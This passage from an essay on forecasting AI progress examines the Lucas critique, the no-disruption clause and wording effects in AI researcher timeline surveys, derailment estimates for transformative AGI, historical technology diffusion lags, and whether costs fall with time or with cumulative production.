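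Lucas accepted that his critique was much less damaging to short-term forecasts. Forecasters already adjusted their equations when recent forecasts had been consistently too high or too low, and their forecasts were good. Lucas argued that this success was no evidence that the same models could predict the effects of a new policy. Short-term forecasts can still fail when a policy changes behaviour immediately. For example, when a government announces that an income tax surcharge is temporary, people spend a larger share of their remaining income, so a forecaster who assumes their old habits predicts too large a fall in spending.

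A trend in capability likewise summarises decisions by investors, developers and officials. It can predict the next two years well and still be useless for predicting the effect of a licensing law. Lucas thought economists could predict responses to policy when governments follow clear, publicly understood rules, but had little hope of predicting responses to novel, improvised measures. Most regulation of a new technology is novel, so past data provide little evidence of how developers will respond to it.

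Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* recounts an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the remedy of Lucas and Thomas Sargent is itself vulnerable to Lucas's critique. If people respond to the rule that a government follows, they should also respond to the chance that the government will change it. Grossman proposes modelling the policymakers' own choices, and distinguishes forecasts from counterfactuals, such as the minister's question about a law that the government may never pass.

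### A four-part test

For small feedbacks, a simple approximation gives the error from ignoring S. If k is the strength of the feedback and H is the number of years ahead, then

error in C after H years ≈ k × (S(0) + S(1) + … + S(H−1))

where the values of S come from a forecast without feedback. In the example these values add up to 22.5 over ten years, so the estimated error is about 2.25. The true error is 2.39, because the approximation leaves out the further response to the extra capability. A forecaster can use this to decide whether to model society's response, by asking four questions:

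1. How strong is the feedback? Halving k from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces capability at year 10 from 12.39 to 11.16, which roughly halves the error.
2. How long is the delay? If society closes only 10% of the gap each year instead of 30%, capability at year 10 is 11.03. Slow feedback can matter as little as weak feedback.
3. How far ahead does the forecast look? If the horizon is shorter than the delay, the forecaster can ignore even strong feedback. Beyond that, the error grows faster than the horizon. In the example, going from five years to ten multiplies it by nine.
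4. Will society keep responding in the same way? If so, a trend fitted to past capability includes much of the feedback, and the forecaster may not need to model S at all. If not, the trend can fail at any horizon.

The answers to the first three questions give the size of an error, which the forecaster should compare with the forecast's existing uncertainty. If a forecast is uncertain by 20% either way, an error of 5% hardly matters, but one of 19% does. For a trend line, the formula should use the difference between the future response and the response already in the trend. A large but steady response may therefore cause less error than a small one that suddenly changes.

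Stability is the hardest of the four to judge from data. Hendry and Santos simulated pairs of series for 100 periods and changed every coefficient drastically after period 75, but kept the long-run averages the same. A standard statistical test for a break detected the change less than 13% of the time. The test almost always detected a much smaller change that moved the averages, even if it lasted only one period. Their series fluctuate around fixed averages, unlike most measures of technological progress, so the percentages won't carry over exactly. Still, a forecaster shouldn't expect the data to show promptly that society has begun to respond differently. Hendry thinks sudden shifts in averages are probably the main reason economic forecasting models have such a poor record, and these shifts are often a surprise even though they are easy to detect afterwards. Pending laws, court cases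 and funding decisions may give earlier warning than the capability series itself.

For driverless cars, the answer depends on how far ahead the forecast looks and on the risk of a ban. A forecast of how often a safety driver will have to take the wheel next year can probably leave out customers, because this year's fares pay for cars that will arrive later. Over ten years the feedback matters, but if the fleet has grown steadily, the past trend already reflects it. A trend from years without a ban doesn't reflect the effects of one, so the forecaster has to model a ban separately if it is a serious possibility.

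## What do AI timeline surveys assume when they rule out major disruption?

Forecasters who can't predict a ban, a war or a depression can instead state that their forecast assumes none will happen. Surveys of AI researchers have done this since at least 2011. They ask when machines will be able to do people's work, and tell respondents to assume that nothing terrible interrupts research in the meantime. This *no-disruption clause* makes the answers conditional forecasts, and their meaning depends on what counts as a disruption.

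### From catastrophe to disruption

In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a questionnaire to participants in the Winter Intelligence Conference. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The 35 people who replied gave a median of 2050 for the 50% chance.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote that question in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report their own survey from 2012 and 2013, in which they changed the wording and told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The median answer was 2040 overall and 2050 among the 29 respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI.

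AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since used Müller and Bostrom's sentence in three surveys. It appears word for word in the *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and in the questionnaire for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) quotes it from the 2023 survey. All three surveys went to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and the 2023 survey also included researchers who had published in one leading journal.

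| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35 | 41% | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Same as 2016 | 2047 |

The dates in the last column aren't strictly comparable. The first two are medians of the years respondents named. For the other three, the researchers fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50%.

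The meaning of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) also changed, so a date for it is of little use without the definition. Müller and Bostrom coined the term for a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical human. AI Impacts kept the name but required that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that their stricter definition should produce later dates. More recently, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reported a group of forecasters' median date for HLMI as 2030, but there the term means AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task.

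The dates in the table are old, since the most recent comes from answers researchers gave in October 2023. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods that the results were coming soon, but as of December 2026, AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published them.

### What counts as a disruption?

The 2011 wording excluded only a global catastrophe that halted progress. The later clause also excludes lesser events, but AI Impacts didn't define "disruption" in the 2016 or 2022 questionnaire, so respondents have to decide which events count.

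Suppose governments require a licence to train large models, and AI progress slows by half. One respondent may decide that nothing has disrupted science, since researchers are still publishing papers, and so include the possibility of licensing in the forecast. Another may consider halving the pace of a whole field a major disruption, and so exclude that possibility.

A voluntary pause is harder to classify. If the leading companies stop training for a year because they are worried about safety, the researchers have interrupted their own work, and many of them may be glad of it. Whether the interruption is "negative" depends on what the respondent thinks of pauses. A chip embargo could cripple AI research in one country while hardly changing human scientific activity as a whole, so the clause, read literally, doesn't exclude it.

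Two researchers with the same beliefs about the technology and about politics could therefore give different dates, and the published results don't separate their interpretations of the question. AI Impacts did let some respondents comment on how they had interpreted it, and those comments would be a good place to start.

The clause is also one-sided. It excludes bad surprises but allows for an investment boom, a wartime crash programme or an unexpected breakthrough. It also mentions only *human* scientific activity, so respondents can still expect AI to speed up AI research. Suppose HLMI takes 20 years at the ordinary pace, 10 years with a boom and 40 years with a disruption, with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The average wait is 22 years across all three cases, 20 years without either surprise and 17.5 years without only the disruption. A forecast under the clause is therefore earlier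 than both an unconditional forecast and a forecast of ordinary progress.

The one-sidedness probably comes from the 2011 question. It made sense to exclude catastrophes, because if a nuclear war destroys the world's laboratories, the arrival date is poor evidence of how hard the technical problem was. There was no such reason to exclude a boom. But once the wording changed from "catastrophe" to "disruption", the clause covered events that are a normal part of how a technology develops.

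There is still a good case for such a clause. Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's path. A researcher who trains neural networks has no special knowledge of the chance of a war over Taiwan, and the clause allows someone else to estimate that. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, who surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), doubt that researchers should be making predictions at all. They argue that the 2023 survey treated its respondents as having privileged access to the future and hid their uncertainty and disagreement. This is a fair objection to reporting a single forecast year, but it applies less to the full results, which show wide disagreement.

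AI researchers and experts on war or politics can successfully divide the work only if both groups mean the same thing by "disruption". Sarma and colleagues state a similar assumption more usefully in their RAND report. They assume that current trends in investment, scaling and improvement persist, then list what might end them: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. A political scientist could estimate the probability of most of these events.

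AI Impacts set choices aside differently when it asked about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. It called a task "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year "if they chose to". This definition sets aside only the laboratory's final decision to implement the task. Whether a laboratory starting in 2035 could build a laundry robot in less than a year still depends on what investors, governments and laboratories choose to do before then.

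### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

AI Impacts asked about the end point of automation in two ways. The HLMI question was about every task, and the other was about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. In both, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore advantages that come from simply being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

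In 2023, the 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 774 who answered the FAOL question gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was larger in the earlier rounds. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) put the FAOL date at 2136 in the 2016 round and 2164 in the 2022 round, which makes the gap 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

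This is odd, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap is present in the raw answers, so the statistical analysis didn't create it. When AI Impacts asked people for the number of years until a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. When it asked other people for the chance by a given time, the median was 50% within 40 years for HLMI, but only 10% within 50 years for FAOL.

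Nor does it seem to come from different kinds of people, since AI Impacts assigned respondents to the questions at random. Something about the questions must be responsible. The 2024 preprint suggests several candidates:

1. Only the HLMI question had the no-disruption clause. Respondents who expected a major disruption would have allowed for it only in their FAOL answers.
2. The FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last occupations that machines would be able to do. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off.
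3. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks.
4. Respondents may have answered about adoption, despite the instruction.

The journal version keeps the first two, omits the last two, and adds that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the researchers do.

There is some evidence that physical work was not respondents' main reason for giving late dates. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. If physical work had been the main reason, we would expect more of them to name manual trades such as plumbing.

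The fourth is easier to believe, because Sarma and colleagues made the same mistake when they read FAOL as requiring deployment. They also attach Müller and Bostrom's old definition of HLMI to the 2023 results, and give the 2047 date without the clause ruling out major disruption. Language models drafted most of their report and people then checked it, so the misreading may not show how a researcher would read the question, but it suggests that the instruction is easy to miss.

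Adamczewski found another pattern that would fit the fourth explanation. For years such as 2080 and 2100, FAOL answers form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, while HLMI answers do not. Some people may have answered about feasibility and others about adoption, although real disagreement about the technology could also produce two clusters.

A split-sample experiment could decide between most of these explanations. Researchers would give each person either the HLMI or the FAOL question, with or without the clause, and with or without earlier questions about particular jobs. In 2023, 2,488 people answered one of the two questions, enough for about 311 people in each of the eight versions. If the clause causes the gap, adding it to the FAOL question should make the forecast date decades earlier, and removing it from the HLMI question should make the date later. If thinking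 about particular jobs causes the gap, asking about truck drivers and surgeons first should make the HLMI date later. To test the adoption reading, researchers could ask everyone afterwards whether an occupation counts as automated if machines could do it but people still do.

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical so that it can report changes over time. That is valuable, but each round has therefore repeated the same combination of differences. Giving half of a future sample the old questions would preserve the comparison over time.

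Until someone runs the experiment, it isn't clear how to combine the two dates. Adamczewski pools them, partly because the media have reported the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. If the gap is only an effect of wording, pooling is reasonable. If the clause causes much of the gap, the pooled figure mixes a conditional forecast with an unconditional one and isn't an estimate of either. AI Impacts was more careful with its first results from 2022, reporting the HLMI figure as conditional on the clause and warning that the figure was probably low because it left out FAOL.

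### Capability and availability in the LEAP surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose AGI forecast of April and May 2026 was an example in the first section. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. The institute has defined the boundary between capability and use in two different ways.

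In 2025 the panel considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. According to the instructions, the scenarios described "AI capabilities, not adoption", and regulation, social norms or slow integration might prevent people from applying AI to everything it could do. The instructions mentioned regulation only as an obstacle to using AI. They didn't tell panellists to assume that regulation wouldn't affect research, so anyone who expected a law to slow research should have allowed for that.

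In 2026 the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a "commercially available" system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. If a company built a system this capable but kept it for its own research, the system would not count as AGI.

| Question | Must the system be on sale? | Disruption ruled out? | Cost limit |
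|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (2016–2023) | No | Yes, if major and negative | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL (2016–2023) | No | None stated | Cheaper than human workers |
| LEAP scenarios (2025) | No | None stated | A professional's 2025 salary for the same time |
| LEAP AGI (2026) | Yes | None stated | Five times the cost of equivalent human labour |

The difference between the cost limits matters over several decades. The 2025 scenarios fix the salary at its 2025 level, so AI can't fail the test by driving down the wages it competes with. The AGI definition fixes human performance at its 2025 level but doesn't specify which year's labour costs apply.

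These differences make the headline dates hard to compare. The LEAP experts' median date for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, was 2047. Both dates are about the same as the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, even though the AGI definition leaves out physical work and the experts answered more than two years later. This may reflect the requirement that the system be for sale, the absence of a no-disruption clause, or more cautious respondents.

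Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, first objected that the survey's "slow" scenario was already very ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panellists had no option for less progress than that, and Bouchard worried that calling so much progress "slow" would raise their expectations. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP paper, replied that panellists had to pick the scenario that *best matched* the world, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Murphy added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

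Bouchard's second objection was that the institute had treated a predicted share of votes as a probability. It had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But a panellist could be certain what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still answer 23%, because they are also certain that the result will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid.

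Murphy at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but the institute later changed its report. By 2 December 2025, as Bouchard noted, the text read that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The corrected statement is accurate, and it means that the figure combines how capable the experts expect AI to be with how they expect their colleagues to describe it.

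Bouchard cited the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts as another effect of wording, produced "essentially just by changing" tasks to occupations. Murphy answered that people can reasonably dispute whether the two are equivalent. Neither mentioned that only one of the questions had the no-disruption clause.

### Two meanings of "assume no disruption"

Even with a perfect definition of disruption, "assume no disruption" could mean either "suppose we learn that none has happened" or "suppose somebody prevents it". The two readings give different probabilities if fast progress makes disruption more likely, for example because it alarms governments or sets off an arms race.

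Suppose the world is equally likely to be fast or slow. In a fast world HLMI arrives by some date unless a disruption prevents it, and in a slow world it doesn't arrive by then in any case. Disruption has a 40% chance in a fast world and a 10% chance in a slow one. Out of 1,000 such worlds we would expect:

| | No disruption | Disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Slow | 450 | 50 | 500 |

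HLMI arrives by the date only in the 300 fast worlds without a disruption. The unconditional chance is therefore 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

If we learn that no disruption has happened, we must be in one of the 750 worlds in the first column. HLMI arrives in 300 of them, so the chance of HLMI is 40%. The absence of disruption keeps the chance down because it is a sign that progress is slow.

If somebody prevents all disruption, HLMI arrives in all 500 fast worlds, so its chance is 50%. In Pearl's notation from the previous section, the 40% is P(HLMI | no disruption) and the 50% is P(HLMI | do(no disruption)).

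A respondent who holds exactly these beliefs could answer the survey with either 40% or 50%, so a reader who wants the unconditional forecast has to guess whether the answer is conditional on no disruption. Multiplying 40% by 75%, the overall chance of no disruption, correctly gives a 30% chance of a *fast* world without disruption. Multiplying 50% by 75% gives 37.5%, which is too high because the 50% should be multiplied by 60%, the chance of avoiding disruption in a *fast* world.

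The order of the three figures depends on whether disruption is more likely in fast or slow worlds. Suppose disruption has a 10% chance in fast worlds and a 40% chance in slow ones, perhaps because a long depression slows research and causes political turmoil. The unconditional chance of reaching the AI milestone in time is then 45%. It rises to 60% if we learn that no disruption has happened, but is still 50% if somebody prevents disruption.

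The ambiguity also affects how much of the HLMI–FAOL gap the clause could explain. In the published 2023 results, as Adamczewski tabulates them, FAOL has a 20% chance of arriving by 2051 and HLMI slightly more than 50%. Suppose the two are the same event and the answers differ only because of the clause. If respondents took the clause to mean that no disruption happens, they must have put the chance of a major disruption by 2051 at 60% or more, because a 40% chance of no disruption times a 50% chance of HLMI already gives 20%. If they took it to mean that somebody prevents disruption, a 30% chance of disruption is enough, provided that disruption happens only in cases where HLMI would otherwise have arrived.

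This calculation is rough because it treats the average answers as one person's beliefs. But 60% seems very high for a major disruption of human science within 28 years. A 30% chance is easier to believe, especially if respondents counted regulation, but that figure holds only if disruption and fast progress coincide perfectly. The clause probably explains some of the gap, and the other differences between the questions explain the rest.

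### Estimating the disruptions instead

Forecasters can also drop the clause and put a probability on each disruption. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. By transformative AGI they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, including physical ones. They divided its arrival by 2043 into ten necessary steps:

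| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Cut running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Invent cheap, good robots and mass-produce them | 60% |
| Massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
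| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depression | 95% |

The product of all ten is 0.4%. The last five are the *derailment factors*, and their product is 38%.

The probabilities in such a list can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say theirs are. In principle, they also chose the right kind of number for disruption. Their 70% for regulation is the chance of avoiding derailment if the technology has otherwise succeeded, so it corresponds to the 60% for fast worlds in the example above, not the 75% for all worlds.

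Thinking conditionally ten times in a row is difficult. When we reach the eighth step, war, we have already assumed a massive expansion of chip production. That means there has probably been no war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, or other countries have replaced them, so the chance of avoiding derailment by war should be higher than it would be without that assumption. Likewise, a war over Taiwan could easily cause a depression, so someone who has assumed that no war derails AI should be less worried about a depression. Regulation, however, should seem more likely to derail AI once the earlier steps are assumed, because governments are more likely to intervene against machines that are about to replace most workers.

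The treatment of disruption has little effect on the claim in the title, although it looks like the most debatable part of the list. Suppose the five derailment figures were ordinary forecasts, made without assuming that any other step had succeeded. The chance of avoiding all five would be 70% if the derailments overlapped as much as possible, and 15% if no two ever happened together. The final answer would then be between about 0.2% and 0.7%. With no risk of derailment at all, it would be only 1.1%.

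The five technical and industrial steps, and the dependence among them, matter far more. An advance that produced the right algorithms might also make learning fast and running costs low. If the second and third steps each had an 80% chance once the first had succeeded, the final probability would be ten times as high, at 4%.

None of the five derailments has stopped AI development since 2023, but that is only weak evidence that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders overestimated the risks. If we spread the combined 62% risk evenly over the period to 2043, the chance of getting through the first three and a half years without a derailment was about 85%.

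The technical steps are the most important to track, and progress on them has been quick. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in expert working time, before AI's success rate falls to 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a baseline of 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is evidence about the algorithms, not about the robots or power stations that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also required. But their low overall probability depended on each of five hard steps remaining doubtful even after the earlier ones had succeeded, and fast progress on the first is a reason to reconsider the next two.

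## What do studies of diffusion show about the link between invention and use?

Economic historians have measured how long people took to adopt earlier technologies, from spinning machines to mobile phones. The delays were usually long, which seems to support forecasting capabilities separately from their consequences. If a technology takes decades to reach most of its users, their response can hardly affect its first years. But many technologies also became cheaper and better because people made and used them, and a forecaster who ignores use will miss those improvements.

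### Corn, motors and the long delay

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why farmers in some parts of the United States had switched to hybrid seed corn years before farmers elsewhere. Stokey (2021), in *Technology diffusion*, calls the study, which covers 1933 to 1956, a classic. The data were Department of Agriculture figures for the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed, as Sutch notes in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*. In each area the share rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and Griliches fitted an S-shaped *logistic curve* to it:

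share in year t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling that the share approaches, a sets the curve's position in time, and b sets how steeply it rises. The share takes 4.4/b years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, which is 4.4 years in an area with b = 1 and almost eighteen in an area with b = 0.25.

Griliches explained all three numbers largely by profit. Farmers switched faster, and more of them eventually switched, where hybrids paid better. The starting dates depended on the seed companies. A hybrid suited to one area might do badly in another, so breeders had to develop new ones, and companies first entered areas where the market was dense and breeding and marketing costs were low. Part of what looks like slow adoption was therefore a wait for seed that companies hadn't yet developed because they expected to sell little of it. This complicates the lesson for forecasters, since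 expected use in those areas influenced when the capability was developed.

Factories took decades to switch to electric motors. According to Devine (1983), steam engines provided around 80% of the capacity for driving factory machinery at the turn of the century. By 1929 electric motors provided about 78%, 45 years after a factory first used one. The economist Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article that compared it with the delayed benefits of computers. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites David's figures for 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, when electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory drive and only 3% of homes had electric light.

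According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), factory owners were slow to switch to electric power because replacing steam-powered plants that still worked didn't pay. Many owners just added electric motors to the old layout, with each motor turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. Builders could then leave out the heavy overhead shafts, put up lighter single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year on the same measure, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

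Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because utilities built large power stations and connected them over wider areas. Industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to other prices once mass immigration from Europe ended, which changed how firms hired and organised workers. David and Wright think these changes together caused the surge. The 45 years therefore depended on economic conditions as well as on the electric motor, and another technology needn't take as long.

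### Lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Records often don't show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of later growth. In their model, a technology arrives as a stream of improved versions. The first few add a lot to productivity, and each later one adds less. A country where use is growing fast, but at a slowing rate, probably started recently, while one with steadier growth started long ago. In a draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) report precise and plausible estimates for two-thirds of 1,278 country-technology pairs, and an average lag between invention and first use of 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39.

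Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Their average lag is 41 years, but it varies enormously:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
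| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Extending this trend to expect almost no lag for AI is risky for two reasons. First, the data on 4G end in 2023, so no country in them could have a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that still lacked 4G can't raise the average. Second, the invention dates mark different events. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs, but 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, after years of development. Dating both from the laboratory, or both from commercial launch, would narrow the difference between their lags. In the terms of the RAND report from the first section, the solar lag is measured from when the capability exists, and the 4G lag from deployment.

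The lag between a technology's invention and its use has probably shortened. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies spread faster throughout the two centuries they studied, a trend that began long before digital technology. But the average lag for past technologies does little to predict the lag for the next one. In data from Fink and colleagues, differences between technologies alone account for 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone account for 28%.

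These lags also cover only the time until a country starts to use a technology, and people may use it very little for years afterwards. Developing economies use the 31 technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the S-curve no longer fits when diffusion is measured by how much people use a technology rather than just how many have it.

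### Learning by using

Solar power's 56-year lag could mean that countries waited to adopt a finished technology, or that the technology took that long to become worth adopting. In the second case, the lag measures improvement as much as diffusion, and some of the improvement may have resulted from early purchases of solar panels.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described one way this can happen in *Learning by using* (1983), a chapter about the minor improvements that determine how much a major innovation eventually raises productivity. Manufacturers learn by making a product, but some things become clear only to people who use it for a long time. Jet engines are the usual example. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) reports from Rosenberg's work that after ten years in service, an engine may cost only 30% as much to maintain as it did at first.

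Von Hippel and Tyre wanted to know why engineers couldn't learn such things in advance. They studied two new machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One inspected the dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the boards. Users had found 27 problems serious enough to repair, and nobody had expected 22 of them.

One surprise was that a camera system that had worked perfectly in the laboratory sometimes failed in the factory, because it couldn't read light yellow circuit boards. The factory had sent the engineers only green sample boards, and nobody had thought to mention that the colour varied. The engineers had also tested the component placer with adhesive tape, because using solder would have brought the laboratory under rules on hazardous materials. On the factory floor, components slid off the mounds of solder paste.

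For 15 of the 22 surprises, the information that would have prevented the problem existed while the engineers were designing the machine. In ten of those cases, the engineers had the information but didn't see that it mattered. A more thorough test might have caught some of these, but a circuit board has countless properties, and its colour mattered only because of the camera the engineers had chosen. No test could have caught the other seven, because users or other engineers created the relevant conditions after the machine arrived. For example, operators discovered that they constantly had to adjust component positions, and asked for an easier command.

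The study covers two machines in one company and counts only the problems that laboratory testing had missed, so it cannot show what share of all learning requires use. It does show a limit on the conceptual claim's usefulness, because the engineers needed a factory to extend the component placer's capabilities, even though those capabilities can be defined without reference to one.

### Does cost fall with time or with production?

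If use improves a technology, the amount of use should help to predict the improvement. Two old rules disagree about this. *Moore's law*, in its general form, has the cost of a technology fall by a constant percentage each year. *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has it fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. With c for cost, t for years and Z for cumulative production relative to today's total:

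Moore: c = c₀ × e^(−mt)

Wright: c = c₀ × Z^(−w)

Cost matters for capability forecasts because a technology is always feasible only at some price. Under Moore's law, cost falls as a function of time alone, but under Wright's law it falls with cumulative production, so the forecaster has to know how much people will buy, which is a consequence of the technology.

Take a battery that costs $100 today. Suppose that its cost has fallen by 20% every two years, and that cumulative production has doubled every two years. Both laws fit this history perfectly. Their forecasts for ten years from now are:

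| Production over the next ten years | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Total keeps doubling every two years | $33 | $33 |
| Subsidies make the total double every year | $33 | $11 |
| Factories stop making the battery | $33 | $100 |

The results in the first row agree because Moore's law and Wright's law are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially. If Z = e^(gt), then t = ln(Z)/g, and substituting this into Moore's law gives c = c₀ × Z^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. The researcher Sahal pointed this out long before anyone had enough data to check it.

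In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected annual cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested the laws by *hindcasting*. For each year in a series, they fitted every law to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Predictability varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. They also found that Wright's and Moore's laws performed similarly because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, as in the first row of the table.

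The small advantage of Wright's law is even less useful in a real forecast. The law predicts cost *at a given level of production*, and Nagy and colleagues knew the later production figures, which a forecaster in 1990 would also have had to predict. In a later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law was again only slightly better than the other law, and their errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size.

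This supports the practical claim for a forecaster who wants only a date, because the calendar is nearly as good a guide as the sales figures as long as production keeps growing as it has. (Even the original Moore's law, about computer chips, wasn't purely a matter of time, since chipmakers adopted it as a target.) But a minister considering a subsidy or a ban needs to know what would happen if that growth changed. The 62 series don't show whether the calendar or the sales figures would then be the better guide, because production grew steadily in most of them.

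More analysis of ordinary market data doesn't help much, because falling costs also raise production. Suppose that cost falls by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production, that demand grows by 5% a year on its own, and that each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%. Production then grows by about 10% a year while cost falls by 5%. An economist who plots cost against production will find that cost falls by 29% with each doubling of production, and may attribute the whole decline to experience, although experience contributed nothing.

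### What wartime production showed

Separating the effects of time and experience on costs requires a period when buyers didn't care much about price and production didn't grow smoothly. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses the Second World War as such a period. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and orders later levelled off or fell. Ford began making one model of armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut back sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour per car kept falling more or less continuously, even while production shrank.

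Lafond and colleagues combined the two laws into one equation,

c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

and estimated a and b from three sets of records:

| Records | Fall in cost per doubling of production | Share of cost decline due to experience |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 67% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices in branches of the War Department | 7% | 46% |

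Experience accounts for roughly half of the decline, and the passage of time accounts for the rest. If that held for the battery, subsidies that doubled its total production every year would bring its cost down to about $19 in ten years, between the forecasts of the two laws. If production stopped, the cost would still fall to about $57.

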